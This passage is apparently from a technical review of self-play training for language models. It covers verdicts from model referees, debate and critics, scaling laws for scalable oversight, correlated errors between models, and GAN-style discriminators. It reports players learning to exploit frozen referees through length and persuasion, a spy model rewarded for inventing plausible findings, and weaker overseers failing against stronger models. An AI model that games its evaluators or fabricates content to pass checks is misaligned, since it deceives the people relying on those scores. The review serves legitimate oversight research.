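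Huang and colleagues also prove a guarantee for an idealised version of G-Zero. Suppose that d features describe an answer. With roughly d²/ε² training pairs, at least one round produces a Generator whose shortfall from the best achievable one is at most about ε + √η, ignoring constants and logarithms. Here ε is the chosen error tolerance, and η measures the harm done by pairs in which the hinted answer was really the worse one. The proof needs several assumptions:

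- An answer's true quality is a weighted sum of its features, and true preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.
- The Proposer's questions cover the questions that matter, and its pairs expose the Generator's weaknesses.
- The wrongly labelled pairs that survive the filter do limited harm.
- Each round runs standard DPO to its exact optimum on all the pairs collected so far.

The main difficulty is the third assumption, that hinted answers are mostly better. If hints regularly make answers worse in the same way, η is large and the guarantee is weak. The theorem also shows only that some round is good, not which one, so a designer would still need a measure of quality to choose when to stop.

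A small test before any training can check the third assumption. People compare a hundred or so pairs of hinted and unaided answers without knowing which is which. If they choose the hinted answer only about half the time, DPO will be training on noise.

### SpyRL: finding the player with missing information

In *From RLVR to RLSVR*, reinforcement learning with self-verifiable rewards (RLSVR) gets its reward from a guessing game. The training code hides a fact, the players do the original task, and then they try to infer the fact from one another's work. Because the code chose the fact, it can mark the guesses exactly. SpyRL applies this to the party game "Who Is the Spy?", which *Vision-Zero* (2025) had already used to train models on images.

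In the story-writing version, four of the five players are civilians, who receive a full writing prompt. The fifth, the spy, receives the same prompt with 20% masked, although the published instructions to players describe the spy as seeing no prompt at all. Each player writes a story, reads all five and votes for the likely spy. A correct vote earns 1 and a wrong vote earns 0.

The writers' rewards depend on the votes they receive. Let S be the number of votes against the spy, C the average number against a civilian, and n the number of civilians. The constants β and λ set the strength of each part:

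- spy's reward = −β × (S − C)
- civilian's reward = (β/n) × (S − C) − λ × (votes against this civilian − C)

Suppose β and λ are both 1, the spy gets three votes, and two civilians get one each. Then C is 0.5 and the spy's reward is −2.5. The two civilians who received a vote earn 0.125 each and the two who received none earn 1.125 each, so the five rewards add up to zero.

The spy has a harder task, so the code compares each reward with a running average for that role. With this correction, training on mathematics raised the average score on seven reasoning benchmarks from 41.4 to 50.4, while without it the average fell to 37.5. Training also has to alternate between writing and voting. When the model trained on both at once, its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 68.2% to 53.1%, whereas alternating raised it to 79.5%.

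### Votes are still verdicts

A rule determines whether a vote is correct, but the writers' rewards come from the votes, which models cast. The paper's algorithm labels these rewards "non-verifiable rewards made by detectors". The voting instructions also tell players to look for shallow stories, weak narrative craft and low creativity, which amounts to a rubric. SpyRL therefore still uses a panel of model referees, but trains them on a question with a known answer. That training seems to help, since accuracy on MATH-500 reached only 72.3% with frozen voters.

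However, the known answer only separates the spy from the civilians. If all five votes correctly go to the spy, every civilian earns the same reward, regardless of story quality. Civilians' rewards differ only when some voters are wrong, and the game has no rule for checking whether those votes go to the weakest story. An original story might attract mistaken votes because it differs from the rest.

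In the paper's test of whether votes track quality, GPT-4o ranked the five texts in each of 100 games for stories and for summaries of government reports. Texts with more votes ranked lower on average. But the rankings included the spy's text, and the spy's missing information could both attract votes and make the text worse. A better test would be to have people rank only the civilians' texts and compare those rankings with the votes.

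The game also rewards the spy for hiding gaps in its knowledge. In a summary, it could invent a plausible finding to replace a masked passage. The spy and the civilians share the same weights, so the habit could carry over to ordinary use. The main summarisation measures are word overlap with a reference summary and GPT-4o's preferences, and neither is designed to catch invented findings.

The results on writing are nevertheless stronger than G-Zero's, because they include human rankings. Ten PhD students ranked anonymous responses to 400 prompts, 40 prompts each. They preferred the SpyRL-trained Qwen3-4B to the untrained model on 80% of prompts from one writing benchmark and 85% from another. Only one student read the responses to each prompt, so the study doesn't measure how far readers agree.

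SpyRL did about as well as conventional training in which GPT-4o refereed using a rubric. It won 48.9% and 48.2% of comparisons with the player GPT-4o had trained on the two benchmarks, and saved about $900 in referee costs. GPT-4o also judged these comparisons, which may have favoured its own player. Against a player trained with a smaller referee, Qwen3.5-27B, SpyRL won 59.3% and 56.2%.

The choice of game task matters too. A model trained on the mathematics version won 40.9% of creative-writing comparisons with the untrained model, while one trained on summaries won 59.1%. SpyRL has no theorem linking votes to quality, so a designer has to choose a task in which missing information makes the work visibly worse. Summarising a long report fits well because a summary that skips a section is incomplete and looks suspicious. Persuasion fits less well because an essay can persuade readers without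 the masked part of its brief, or follow the whole brief and still be dull.

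## Choosing how capable the referee must be relative to the players

It is tempting to choose a referee that ranks above the players on general benchmarks. But such rankings mix three abilities, and a model can be ahead on one and behind on another:

- **Solving** is producing good work. It shows in how often a model's own answers are right, or its own essays good.
- **Judging** is telling good work from bad. Its measure is J, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate.
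- **Persuading** is winning verdicts, deserved or not. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, measured it as the share of debates in which a referee picked a model's side, which takes no answer key.

A referee needs to judge well even as training makes the players more persuasive. Its ability to solve the problems itself matters less directly. Zhou's referee, Qwen3-4B, solved 93% of the school mathematics problems on its own, while the handicapped player solved only about 20%. Yet the referee's J on the trained player's answers was just 0.06.

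### When judging is easier than producing

Judging an answer is easier than producing one when a single flaw is enough to reject it. A referee can reject a program by finding one input on which it fails, while the player has to write a program that works on every input. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested models that solved 60–74% of hard programming problems and logic puzzles. The same models were right 76–91% of the time when they judged whether a given answer was correct. Part of that difference comes from the yes-or-no format, because a referee that accepted every answer from a player with 74% accuracy would be right 74% of the time.

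The advantage shrinks when checking means redoing the work. A player can, with almost no effort, write that shop takings rose by 31% after a city banned cars. Finding out whether the figure is true may take an hour, and a referee that only reads the essay can't do it.

Seeing an answer can also make judging harder. Zhou told Qwen3-4B to recompute each answer and reject it when unsure, but the model still accepted 72% of the trained player's wrong answers. Making a referee write down its own answer first avoids much of this problem, but its judgments then depend on how well it can solve the task. When Zhou used this method to pick the best of 16 programs, the referee–truth gap fell from 0.378 to 0.227 for an 8-billion-parameter referee but rose from 0.588 to 0.637 for a 1.7-billion-parameter one, because most of the smaller model's own solutions were wrong.

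### What a larger referee changes

Zhou also had several referees grade the same mathematics answers, from before and after the 4-billion-parameter player trained on its own verdicts. The other referees took no part in that training. These figures come from one seed:

| Referee | False-positive rate, before → after | J, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the player's own model) | 0.651 → 0.906 | 0.313 → 0.059 |
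| Qwen3-8B | 0.585 → 0.833 | 0.360 → 0.102 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.569 → 0.766 | 0.377 → 0.165 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.480 → 0.568 | 0.270 → 0.082 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.764 → 0.918 | 0.207 → 0.051 |

Within the Qwen family, larger referees judged better. But even the 14-billion-parameter referee accepted 77% of the trained player's wrong answers, up from 57% before training. Since only about a fifth of all the answers were right, fewer than a quarter of those it accepted were right. Across families, size did not reliably predict accuracy. Gemma, at three times the player's size, did slightly worse as a referee than the player's own model. Llama accepted the fewest wrong answers, but after training it also rejected about 35% of the right ones.

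*SCOPE* seems to suggest the opposite. In its training loop, a Challenger writes a task from a Wikipedia article, and a Solver, which isn't given the article, answers by searching. A frozen referee, which has the article, writes a rubric from it and marks each answer yes or no on every criterion. The experiments used an 8-billion-parameter Solver and varied the sizes of the models that wrote the rubric and graded the answers. Changing the grader from 4 to 32 billion parameters changed the Solver's average score on eight open-ended benchmarks by only 0.7 points. Compared with an 8-billion-parameter rubric writer, one with 4 billion lowered the average by 2.8 points, while one with 32 billion raised it by only 0.5.

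The two results are compatible because the graders had different tasks. Zhou's referees had to decide whether a whole solution was right, with nothing to compare it against. The *SCOPE* grader answered narrow questions, such as whether an answer gave a particular date or sum of money, and a small model can do that about as well as a large one. Choosing those questions was the hard part. The smallest rubric writer often left out the article's specific facts, so any answer on the right topic could pass.

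The experiments also measured different things. Zhou counted the wrong answers that each referee accepted. The *SCOPE* comparison used benchmark scores, awarded by another model, after one round of 20 training steps, so the small grader may have made mistakes that didn't show up in those scores. Rubrics didn't prevent exploitation either. Over three rounds without a length penalty, the Solver wrote increasingly long answers, and its average score fell to 32.8, below its starting score of 37.7.

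For writing tasks, this suggests prioritizing a more capable rubric writer over a more capable grader, provided that the criteria can be concrete. A small grader is suited to a question like "Does the essay answer the objection that deliveries would become slower?", whereas "Is the essay persuasive?" requires it to decide what makes an essay persuasive and then judge whether this one is.

### Help from a stronger critic

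A weak referee might judge an answer well enough if a stronger model pointed out the answer's flaws. Researchers first tested this through debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers and a referee chooses between them.

Khan and colleagues tested debate with questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters had read the story, but the referee saw only their arguments and quotations that a program had checked against the text. With GPT-4 Turbo debaters, model referees chose the right answer 76% of the time and human referees 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without help. In the comparison condition, consultancy, one model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, and accuracy was 54% for model referees and 78% for people. More persuasive debaters, matched against equally skilled opponents, made the referee more accurate, while more persuasive consultants, who had no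 opponent, made it less accurate.

These referees lacked the story, so debate could help simply by giving them facts from it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science, with 128 questions each. The debaters were copies of Gemini Pro 1.5, and the referees were equally strong or weaker. Debate beat consultancy on every task. But when a weaker referee had all the information, debate gave it little or no advantage over answering the question alone. And when consultants could choose which answer to defend, referees were as likely to believe them when they chose the wrong answer as when they chose the right one.

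Neither study trained debaters on the referee's verdicts. Both also assigned at least one debater a side, so some models had to defend answers they would not have chosen. Elasky and colleagues did not assign sides, and studied when a critic helps a referee that can see everything. One strong model proposed an answer, and a second copy, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. The two models then argued their cases, and a weaker referee accepted or rejected the answer. In the consultancy condition, only the proposer spoke.

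The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. The main measure, macro-F1, averages how well a referee identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a referee that accepts everything scores poorly. Elasky and colleagues also reviewed transcripts of correct verdicts to see how often the referee had worked through the problem itself.

| Strong model / referee | Task | Solved alone | Gain in macro-F1 from debate over consultancy | Referee checked for itself, consultancy → debate |
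|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% / 65.2% | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% / 12.5% | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% / 28.8% | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% / 59.0% | +1.4 points | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 points | 67% → 53% |

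The last two changes are within statistical noise. Differences in judging fit those failures better than differences in solving do. In the three successful pairings, the critic classified answers better than the referee did alone, but the gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its referee, and the smaller Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better. Differences in solving don't explain the failures, because the gpt-oss models were 8.7 points apart and the larger Qwen pair 8.5 points apart, yet only the Qwen referee benefited.

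The referees in the failed pairings also tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of checking it. A weak critic and an unquestioning referee always occurred together, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

Where debate worked, it cut the false-positive rate by 7 to 10 points and left the false-negative rate about the same. For training, reducing false positives is more useful than reducing false negatives. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, so a designer who only wants better verdicts can skip the rebuttals. With the critic's help, these referees scored within 3 points of the critic's own score, so the critic's judging ability probably limits how much it can help.

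Elasky and colleagues then tried a larger referee on the first pairing's transcripts. Grading answers alone, the 35-billion-parameter referee had a macro-F1 of 0.661 and the 122-billion-parameter referee had 0.801. Given the critic's opening statement as well, they scored 0.846 and 0.847. Giving the small referee one critique from the larger model therefore improved grading more than having the larger model grade answers alone, although both options require running the larger model.

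The wording of the referee's instructions also affected the results. Removing several paragraphs that urged scepticism raised the small referee's score on answers alone from 0.661 to 0.746 and reduced debate's advantage over consultancy to 7.3 points. A referee's judging ability therefore depends on its prompt as well as the model, and needs to be measured again when the prompt changes.

Elasky and colleagues tested only five pairings, each with a proposer, critic and referee from a single developer. They measured verdicts on fixed answers and did not train players on those verdicts. They suggest that critics could expose hidden assumptions or inconsistencies in open-ended work, but did not test this. For essays, "a better classifier" would have to mean a critic that agrees with human readers more often than the referee does.

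### Oversight as a contest between unequal players

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, modelled how well a weaker overseer holds out against a stronger opponent. They gave each model two Elo ratings per game, one as overseer and one as opponent. Elo ratings come from chess and predict the chance of winning:

overseer's chance = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating)/400))

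An overseer with the same rating as its opponent wins 50% of the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time. Engels and colleagues then related skill at each game to general ability, measured by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. In their model, game skill stays flat below some minimum general ability, then rises in a straight line until it levels off. If an overseer on the sloping part gains half a point of game skill for each point of general ability, another 200 points of general ability would raise its game rating by 100 and its chance of beating a previously equal opponent from 50% to 64%.

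In debates on TruthfulQA questions, the referee's skill rose with general ability while the debaters' skill stayed flat, which is encouraging for using a more capable referee. But in a game about hidden flaws in code, the attackers' skill rose faster than the inspectors'.

The fitted lines also predict that, against an opponent 400 general points ahead, oversight succeeds 51.7% of the time in debate and between 9% and 14% of the time in the other three games, even with the best number of intermediate overseers. A referee choosing at random would succeed half the time in debate, so the higher figure doesn't show that debate is much safer. The 400-point gap is also an extrapolation, because the tested models spanned only 274 points.

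The bigger problem for self-play is that these curves tie skill to general ability. Training against a referee can make a player more persuasive without improving its general ability, as it did in Zhou's experiments. The curves could help in choosing the first referee, but they can't predict how long it will remain good enough.

### Referees that share the players' mistakes

A referee can also fail because it makes the same mistakes as the players. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies.

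Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the answer key for grading other models. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the grader, especially those from the same company, because mistakes they shared with the grader were counted as correct. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because their right answers were marked wrong on questions the grader had got wrong. A referee that compares players' answers with its own therefore can't reward a player for becoming more accurate than the referee.

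Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar bias when referees graded free-text answers without a key. They measured the similarity between two models with a statistic called CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree by chance. If that is 50% and the models actually agree 70% of the time, CAPA is 0.4. The full version uses the probabilities that models assign to each option, not just their final choices.

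Nine referees graded 39 models, and every referee gave higher scores to models more similar to itself. The correlation between similarity and score was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for the models' true accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama was 10 points more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions.

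Goel and colleagues also found, across 130 models, that mistakes became more alike as accuracy rose. Upgrading both the players and the referee may therefore make the referee's mistakes more like the players'. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also reports shared errors in rubric grading that persisted when the tests used each vendor's higher tier. Choosing a referee from another family is sensible but not guaranteed to help, as Llama's low J in Zhou's comparison shows.

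### Measuring the referee as the players improve

Since neither size nor family settles the question, the practical answer is to measure judging on the players' own work:

1. Before training, collect about 200 outputs from the current players, with several for each task, since GRPO compares outputs within a task.
2. Sort the outputs into good and bad with an answer key, or with human readers who don't know the referee's verdicts. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, likewise recommend a small set of trusted examples for estimating referees' accuracy and finding the mistakes they share.
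3. Run each candidate referee with the exact prompt it will use in training, and compare their J values.
4. If the design includes a critic, measure its J on the same outputs. Read some verdicts to see whether the referee checks the critic's claims.
5. Repeat the measurement at regular intervals, with new outputs each time.

Here is an invented example for persuasive essays, with 200 new essays at each check:

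| | Step 0 | Step 200 | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good essays, according to readers | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| Good essays accepted | 72 (90%) | 88 (88%) | 80 (80%) |
| Bad essays accepted | 36 of 120 (30%) | 45 of 100 (45%) | 75 of 100 (75%) |
| J | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| Training score (share accepted) | 54% | 66.5% | 77.5% |

The score rises by about the same amount in each half of the run, but the essays improve only in the first half. By step 400, the referee is no longer capable enough to judge the players' essays reliably. It accepts most of the bad ones and also rejects more of the good ones than before, perhaps because their arguments have become harder to follow.

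The standard error of J is the square root of TPR × (1 − TPR)/good + FPR × (1 − FPR)/bad, where TPR and FPR are the true- and false-positive rates, and "good" and "bad" are the numbers of good and bad essays. At step 400 it is about 0.06, so the true J could easily be zero even though the measured J is 0.05. Essays on the same topic resemble one another, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger. At step 200, J is still well above zero, so the designer could return to that checkpoint and look for a better referee.

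Repeating the original test would not have shown the decline. A frozen referee given the same prompt and the same essays from step 0 would still score about 0.60.

Any replacement referee should be tested on the essays from step 400, since they may fool it too. In Zhou's experiment, replacing the 4-billion-parameter referee with the 14-billion-parameter one at step 400 would have raised J only from 0.059 to 0.165. Even a replacement with a J of 0.45 would need regular checks, because the players could learn to fool it once they trained against it.

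## What generative adversarial networks showed about learned referees

If players learn to exploit a frozen referee, one response is to keep training the referee on the players' latest output. Researchers have done this since 2014 with generative adversarial networks (GANs), which became known for generating images. GANs are a useful guide for language self-play because researchers have studied both how a learned referee keeps up with a player and how training the two together can fail.

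### A generator against a discriminator

In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) trained two neural networks against each other. The generator turns random noise into samples, such as images of handwritten digits. The discriminator receives real and generated samples and estimates the probability, D(x), that a sample x is real. In self-play terms, the generator is a player and the discriminator is a referee trained alongside it.

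Both networks train on the same quantity:

V = average of log D(x) over real samples + average of log(1 − D(x)) over generated samples

The discriminator maximises V by scoring real samples near 1 and generated ones near 0. The generator minimises V by producing samples that score highly. This is a minimax game, written min_G max_D V(D, G).

Suppose that a sample x occurs with probability p_data(x) in the real data and p_gen(x) in the generator's output. It contributes p_data(x) × log D(x) + p_gen(x) × log(1 − D(x)) to V. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best possible discriminator:

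D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_gen(x))

For example, suppose that 80% of real poems are in free verse and 20% rhyme, and that the discriminator considers nothing else.

| Generator writes (free verse / rhymed) | D* for free verse | D* for rhymed | Generator gains by writing more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% / 60% | 0.67 | 0.25 | Free verse |
| 100% / 0% | 0.44 | 1.00 | Rhymed verse |
| 0% / 100% | 1.00 | 0.17 | Free verse |
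| 80% / 20% | 0.50 | 0.50 | Neither |

The last row is the only one where the generator has no reason to change. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that, in general, V against the best discriminator reaches its minimum of −log 4 exactly when the generator's output matches the real data, and the discriminator can then only guess.

The table also shows that D* doesn't measure quality. The same free-verse poem scores 0.67 against one generator and 0.44 against another, because the score depends on how common such poems are in the generator's output. Even a perfect generator's poems would score only 0.5. Scores from different training steps are therefore not comparable, and a rising discriminator score is not evidence of progress.

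If the discriminator were frozen at the first row, it would keep rewarding free verse until the generator stopped rhyming altogether. Retraining the discriminator corrects this overshoot.

### How the training fails

Early in training, the generator can lose its training signal because the discriminator easily recognises its poor samples. If the discriminator gives them all a score D of about 0.001, the generator's original objective, log(1 − D), is nearly flat, so a slightly better sample barely improves it. Goodfellow and colleagues had the generator maximise log D instead. At D = 0.001, this raises the size of the slope with respect to the discriminator's raw output (before conversion to a probability) from 0.001 to 0.999. GRPO has a similar problem with lost signal when a yes-or-no referee rejects every essay in a group.

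**Cycling.** In the table, a generator that responds fully to each new discriminator jumps from the first row to the second, then to the third, then back to the second. It never settles at 80/20, even though each move is the best response to the current discriminator. Smaller steps make cycling less likely.

**Mode collapse.** The generator may produce only a few kinds of sample, as in the second row. Goodfellow and colleagues called this "the Helvetica scenario" and warned that it can happen when the generator trains too long without updating the discriminator. Each sample may look fine on its own, so a frozen referee that reads one essay at a time won't detect it.

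Goodfellow and colleagues proved that training converges under the strong assumptions that the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step and that training adjusts the generator's distribution directly. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) likewise says that the game converges if both players can be updated "directly in function space". In practice, training adjusts the networks' weights, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

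### Why text was harder

With an image, the generator can use the discriminator's gradient to make a pixel slightly brighter. Text consists of discrete tokens, so the generator can't change "cat" slightly toward "dog". The gradient therefore can't pass through the text to the generator.

*SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) uses the discriminator's score as a reinforcement-learning reward instead. To estimate the value of a single word, it completes the text from that point several times and averages the discriminator's scores for the completed texts. This method needs only a score, so it would work with any referee that gives one.

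*Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) showed that SeqGAN and its successors had appeared to write better text than models trained only to predict the next word of real text because the comparisons mostly measured quality and ignored diversity. A model can score well on quality by repeating one good sentence. Lowering a model's temperature, which makes it favour its most likely words, similarly raises quality and reduces diversity, without any adversarial training.

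One common test used text from an artificial language, so that researchers could calculate exactly how likely each generated text was. On a scale where lower is better, SeqGAN scored 8.74 and the best of its successors in the comparison scored 6.91. A likelihood-trained model scored 9.40 at the normal temperature of 1, but 5.50 at 0.4 and 4.58 at 0.001, where it writes practically the same text every time.

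Caccia and colleagues then measured quality and diversity together over a range of temperatures. On news text, likelihood training beat the GANs throughout the range. At a temperature of 0.8, the likelihood-trained model's sentences overlapped more with real news than those of LeakGAN, a successor to SeqGAN (BLEU-5 of 0.32 against 0.27), and less with one another (0.41 against 0.51). Caccia and colleagues gave their own GAN six times as many tuning trials as the likelihood model, but it still did worse. The GAN's output became much less varied as soon as adversarial training began.

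Most language GANs started from a likelihood-trained model. *Training Language GANs from Scratch* (de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) removed this pretraining. Its model, ScratchGAN, used a discriminator that scored every word, very large batches, and regularisation to stop the discriminator from memorising its training sentences. On news text, the distance between real and generated sentences, measured with numerical representations of their meaning, was 0.015. It was 0.084 for a model similar to SeqGAN, also trained without likelihood pretraining. None of ScratchGAN's 50 runs with different random seeds collapsed.

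ScratchGAN slightly outperformed likelihood training on this distance, but it predicted real text much less well, with a perplexity of 154 against 42 (lower is better). Perplexity favours likelihood training, which optimises it directly, but separate tests also suggested that ScratchGAN's sentences were less varied. Adversarial training could therefore be stable, but it offered little clear benefit.

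The temperature comparison is worth repeating in language self-play. If the starting model, sampled at a lower temperature, writes essays as good and as varied as the trained player's, training has mainly narrowed the output. One simple way to measure variety is to count the distinct arguments in 16 essays on the same question.

### The missing supply of real examples

A discriminator always has correct labels, because the training code tracks which samples are real. Without real samples, the first term of the GAN objective V disappears, and the discriminator can maximise the remaining term by scoring every sample 0.

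A referee in open-ended self-play often has no collection of essays known to be good, so its standard comes from its earlier training or from a rubric. Some recent methods, including J-Zero and EvoLM, update the referee's side during self-play, but new essays don't come with labels. If a model supplies the labels, its mistakes enter the referee's training. Wang and colleagues warn that players and evaluators that adapt to each other often converge on shared blind spots instead of removing them.

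Collecting human essays would help, but a discriminator trained on them would judge whether an essay looks human, which is different from whether it is good. It might recognise human essays by their spelling mistakes, and the player would then learn to misspell. It might also miss an invented statistic. Since the game is solved when the player matches the examples, it doesn't reward writing better than the examples.

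### Discriminators for large language models

The idea returned in methods that compare a large language model's answers with human or expert ones. SPIN (2024) uses pairs of answers to train the model to prefer the human-written one to one written by its previous version. It has no separate discriminator, because the reward is implicit in the model's own probabilities, as in DPO. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) expresses this as a minimax game, in which a reward function widens the gap in reward between the preferred answers and the model's, and the model is trained to close it.

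Adversarial Preference Optimization (APO) alternates between training a reward model and training a separate language model. The reward model learns to score reference answers above the language model's current answers, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores higher.

A discriminator can serve as a reward model. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a discriminator that replaces p_data in the formula for D* with a term proportional to e^R, where R is a learned reward. Training the discriminator to recognise expert behaviour therefore also trains R. *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* (2025) applied the general idea to creative writing, using an adversarially trained detector's score directly as the reward.

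The strongest results on an open-ended task come from Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*. Their method, RARO, uses one model in both roles:

1. The player answers a question for which the dataset has an expert answer.
2. The discriminator sees both answers without being told which is which. It reasons about them, then picks the one it takes to be the expert's or declares a tie.
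3. The player earns 1 if the discriminator picks its answer and 0.6 for a tie. The discriminator earns 1 for picking the expert's answer and 0.5 or 0.55 for a tie.
4. A GRPO update trains the model on both roles together.

Cai and colleagues tested this on Countdown (combining four numbers to make 24), on DeepMath (general mathematics) and on poetry. The Countdown model had 1.5 billion parameters and the other two had 7 billion. All figures are percentages:

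| Task and measure | Before training | Imitating expert answers | RARO | Training with an answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, accuracy | 2.0 | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| DeepMath, accuracy | 44.2 | 42.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Poetry, wins against the human poem | 1.2 | 5.9 | 25.0 | – |

The mathematics gains are real, because a program checked the answers. But two matching answers on DeepMath are an obvious tie, so the expert answer probably works partly as an answer key. Two poems never match, which makes the poetry result more relevant to essays but less certain. GPT-5 decided the winners on 256 prompts, with no human readers, and the player still lost or tied three-quarters of the comparisons.

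Cai and colleagues also used the trained discriminator to choose among several answers to each question, which helped the 7-billion-parameter player in mathematics but not in poetry. Its accuracy on DeepMath rose from 57.5% to 68.4%, while its win rate against human poems, as judged by GPT-5, stayed at 25.0%. A 3-billion-parameter player did improve in poetry, from 17.2% to 21.9%.

### Which remedies carry over

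*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared a frozen discriminator with one that kept training. The paper's method, GAD, trains a small model to imitate a stronger one, GPT-5-Chat, using only GPT-5-Chat's written answers. The discriminator learns to score those answers above the small model's, and its score is used as the GRPO reward.

When Chi and colleagues froze the discriminator, the player began exploiting it after about 300 steps, and the player's answers grew to as many as 1,300 tokens. They saw no reward hacking over thousands of steps when they kept updating the discriminator. This is direct evidence that updating a referee can prevent at least one kind of severe exploitation in open-ended chat when genuine reference answers are available.

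GAD also improved the answers, according to GPT-4o and people. On held-out chat prompts, GPT-4o's score for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 50.0 to 52.1, compared with 50.6 for ordinary imitation and 51.7 for GPT-5-Chat itself. People preferred GAD's answers more than half the time in almost all comparisons with the starting models and with ordinary imitation.

However, the player's average answer grew from 322 to 439 tokens, which is a third longer than GPT-5-Chat's average answer. GPT-4o may have scored the answers higher for their extra length, and Chi and colleagues also used its scores to choose which checkpoint to report. So a milder form of exploitation could have persisted despite the updates.

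Goodfellow and colleagues allowed several discriminator updates for each generator update, though they used one in their experiments. In GAD, the discriminator needed preliminary training to keep up with the player. Without it, a 7-billion-parameter player's score fell from 50.8 to 49.0, about the same as with ordinary imitation. Replacing a 3-billion-parameter discriminator with a 7-billion-parameter one lowered a 3-billion-parameter player's score from 48.9 to 47.8.

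The evidence for training the player more slowly is weaker. Caccia and colleagues' best GANs had the smallest learning rates, but they may have done best only because they stayed closest to the likelihood-trained model. In RARO, changing the player's share of the training loss had a modest effect. On poetry, the validation score was 64.0 with a share of four-fifths, 68.8 with two-thirds and 66.2 with one-third.

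Replay means training the discriminator on earlier answers as well as current ones, so that the player can't gain reward by returning to an old trick. In RARO, half of the discriminator's examples come from a store of all past answers. Without this store, a 1.5-billion-parameter player's accuracy on DeepMath fell from 41.3% to 35.4%, about what imitation alone achieved. After around 300 steps, the discriminator's reward began to swing widely, which Cai and colleagues attribute to the player cycling through tricks. Eventually the discriminator labeled everything a tie, and learning stopped.

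*Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) added replay to GAD. Comparisons from roughly the last 16 steps filled half of each discriminator batch, while the player still trained only on new answers. Averaged over four sets of chat prompts, replay scored 1.0 to 2.0 points higher than GAD, depending on the player and on which of three model judges scored the answers. Every evaluation comparison favoured replay, though they were not independent because they shared prompts. In one run, the discriminator's accuracy fell below chance once with replay, compared with six times without it.

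Ma and colleagues explain the benefit using an example with two kinds of answer, A and B. The reference answers are 80% A, while the player's current answers are only 20% A, so the ideal discriminator scores A above B by log 16, or 2.77. If half of the player's answers in the batch come from earlier versions that wrote 50% A, the gap shrinks to 2.01. The reward then depends less on what the player writes at any single step.

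The disadvantage of replay is that it slows correction. Suppose the poetry generator moves from 40% free verse to 100%, and half of the discriminator's generated poems come from the earlier stage. The mixture is 70% free verse, still below the real 80%, so the discriminator keeps rewarding free verse although the generator already writes too much of it. In Ma and colleagues' analysis, replay makes the reward more accurate only if the reduction in noise exceeds the error that outdated samples add.

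ScratchGAN got about the same results with replay, which means training against past versions, as without it. Perhaps its large batches had already made training stable. Replay is still a sensible default for a co-evolving referee, because old essays take little storage and mixing them in doesn't require a larger batch.

**Regularisation.** Larger batches improved ScratchGAN the most, but regularising the discriminator with dropout, weight decay and layer normalisation also helped substantially. The studies of GAD and RARO focused on other design choices, so it is less clear how much these techniques help when the discriminator is a large language model.

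The risk of overfitting still applies to model referees. When de Masson d'Autume and colleagues tried small datasets, the discriminator quickly overfitted to the training text. Cai and colleagues had about 40,000 poems, whereas someone training a model to write persuasive essays may have only a few hundred good examples. A discriminator could memorise those and reject everything else, including excellent new essays. This is easy to check by keeping some human essays out of training. If the discriminator identifies the training essays as human much more reliably than the held-out ones, it has started to memorise.

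## Choosing between a frozen referee and one that learns

A referee for essays usually lacks the genuine examples that a GAN's discriminator learns from, so updating it can teach it something false. Freezing it avoids that risk and keeps its scores comparable throughout training, but the players may become too good for it to judge or learn to exploit it. A referee that learns can keep up with the players, but it may also pick up their mistakes.

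### The ceiling that a frozen referee sets

Players outgrow a referee when it can no longer distinguish their better work from their worse. Suppose a referee can detect whether an essay answers an objection, but not whether the answer is sound. Its judgments are useful while some essays ignore objections. Once every essay includes some answer, those judgments can no longer help players get better at answering objections.

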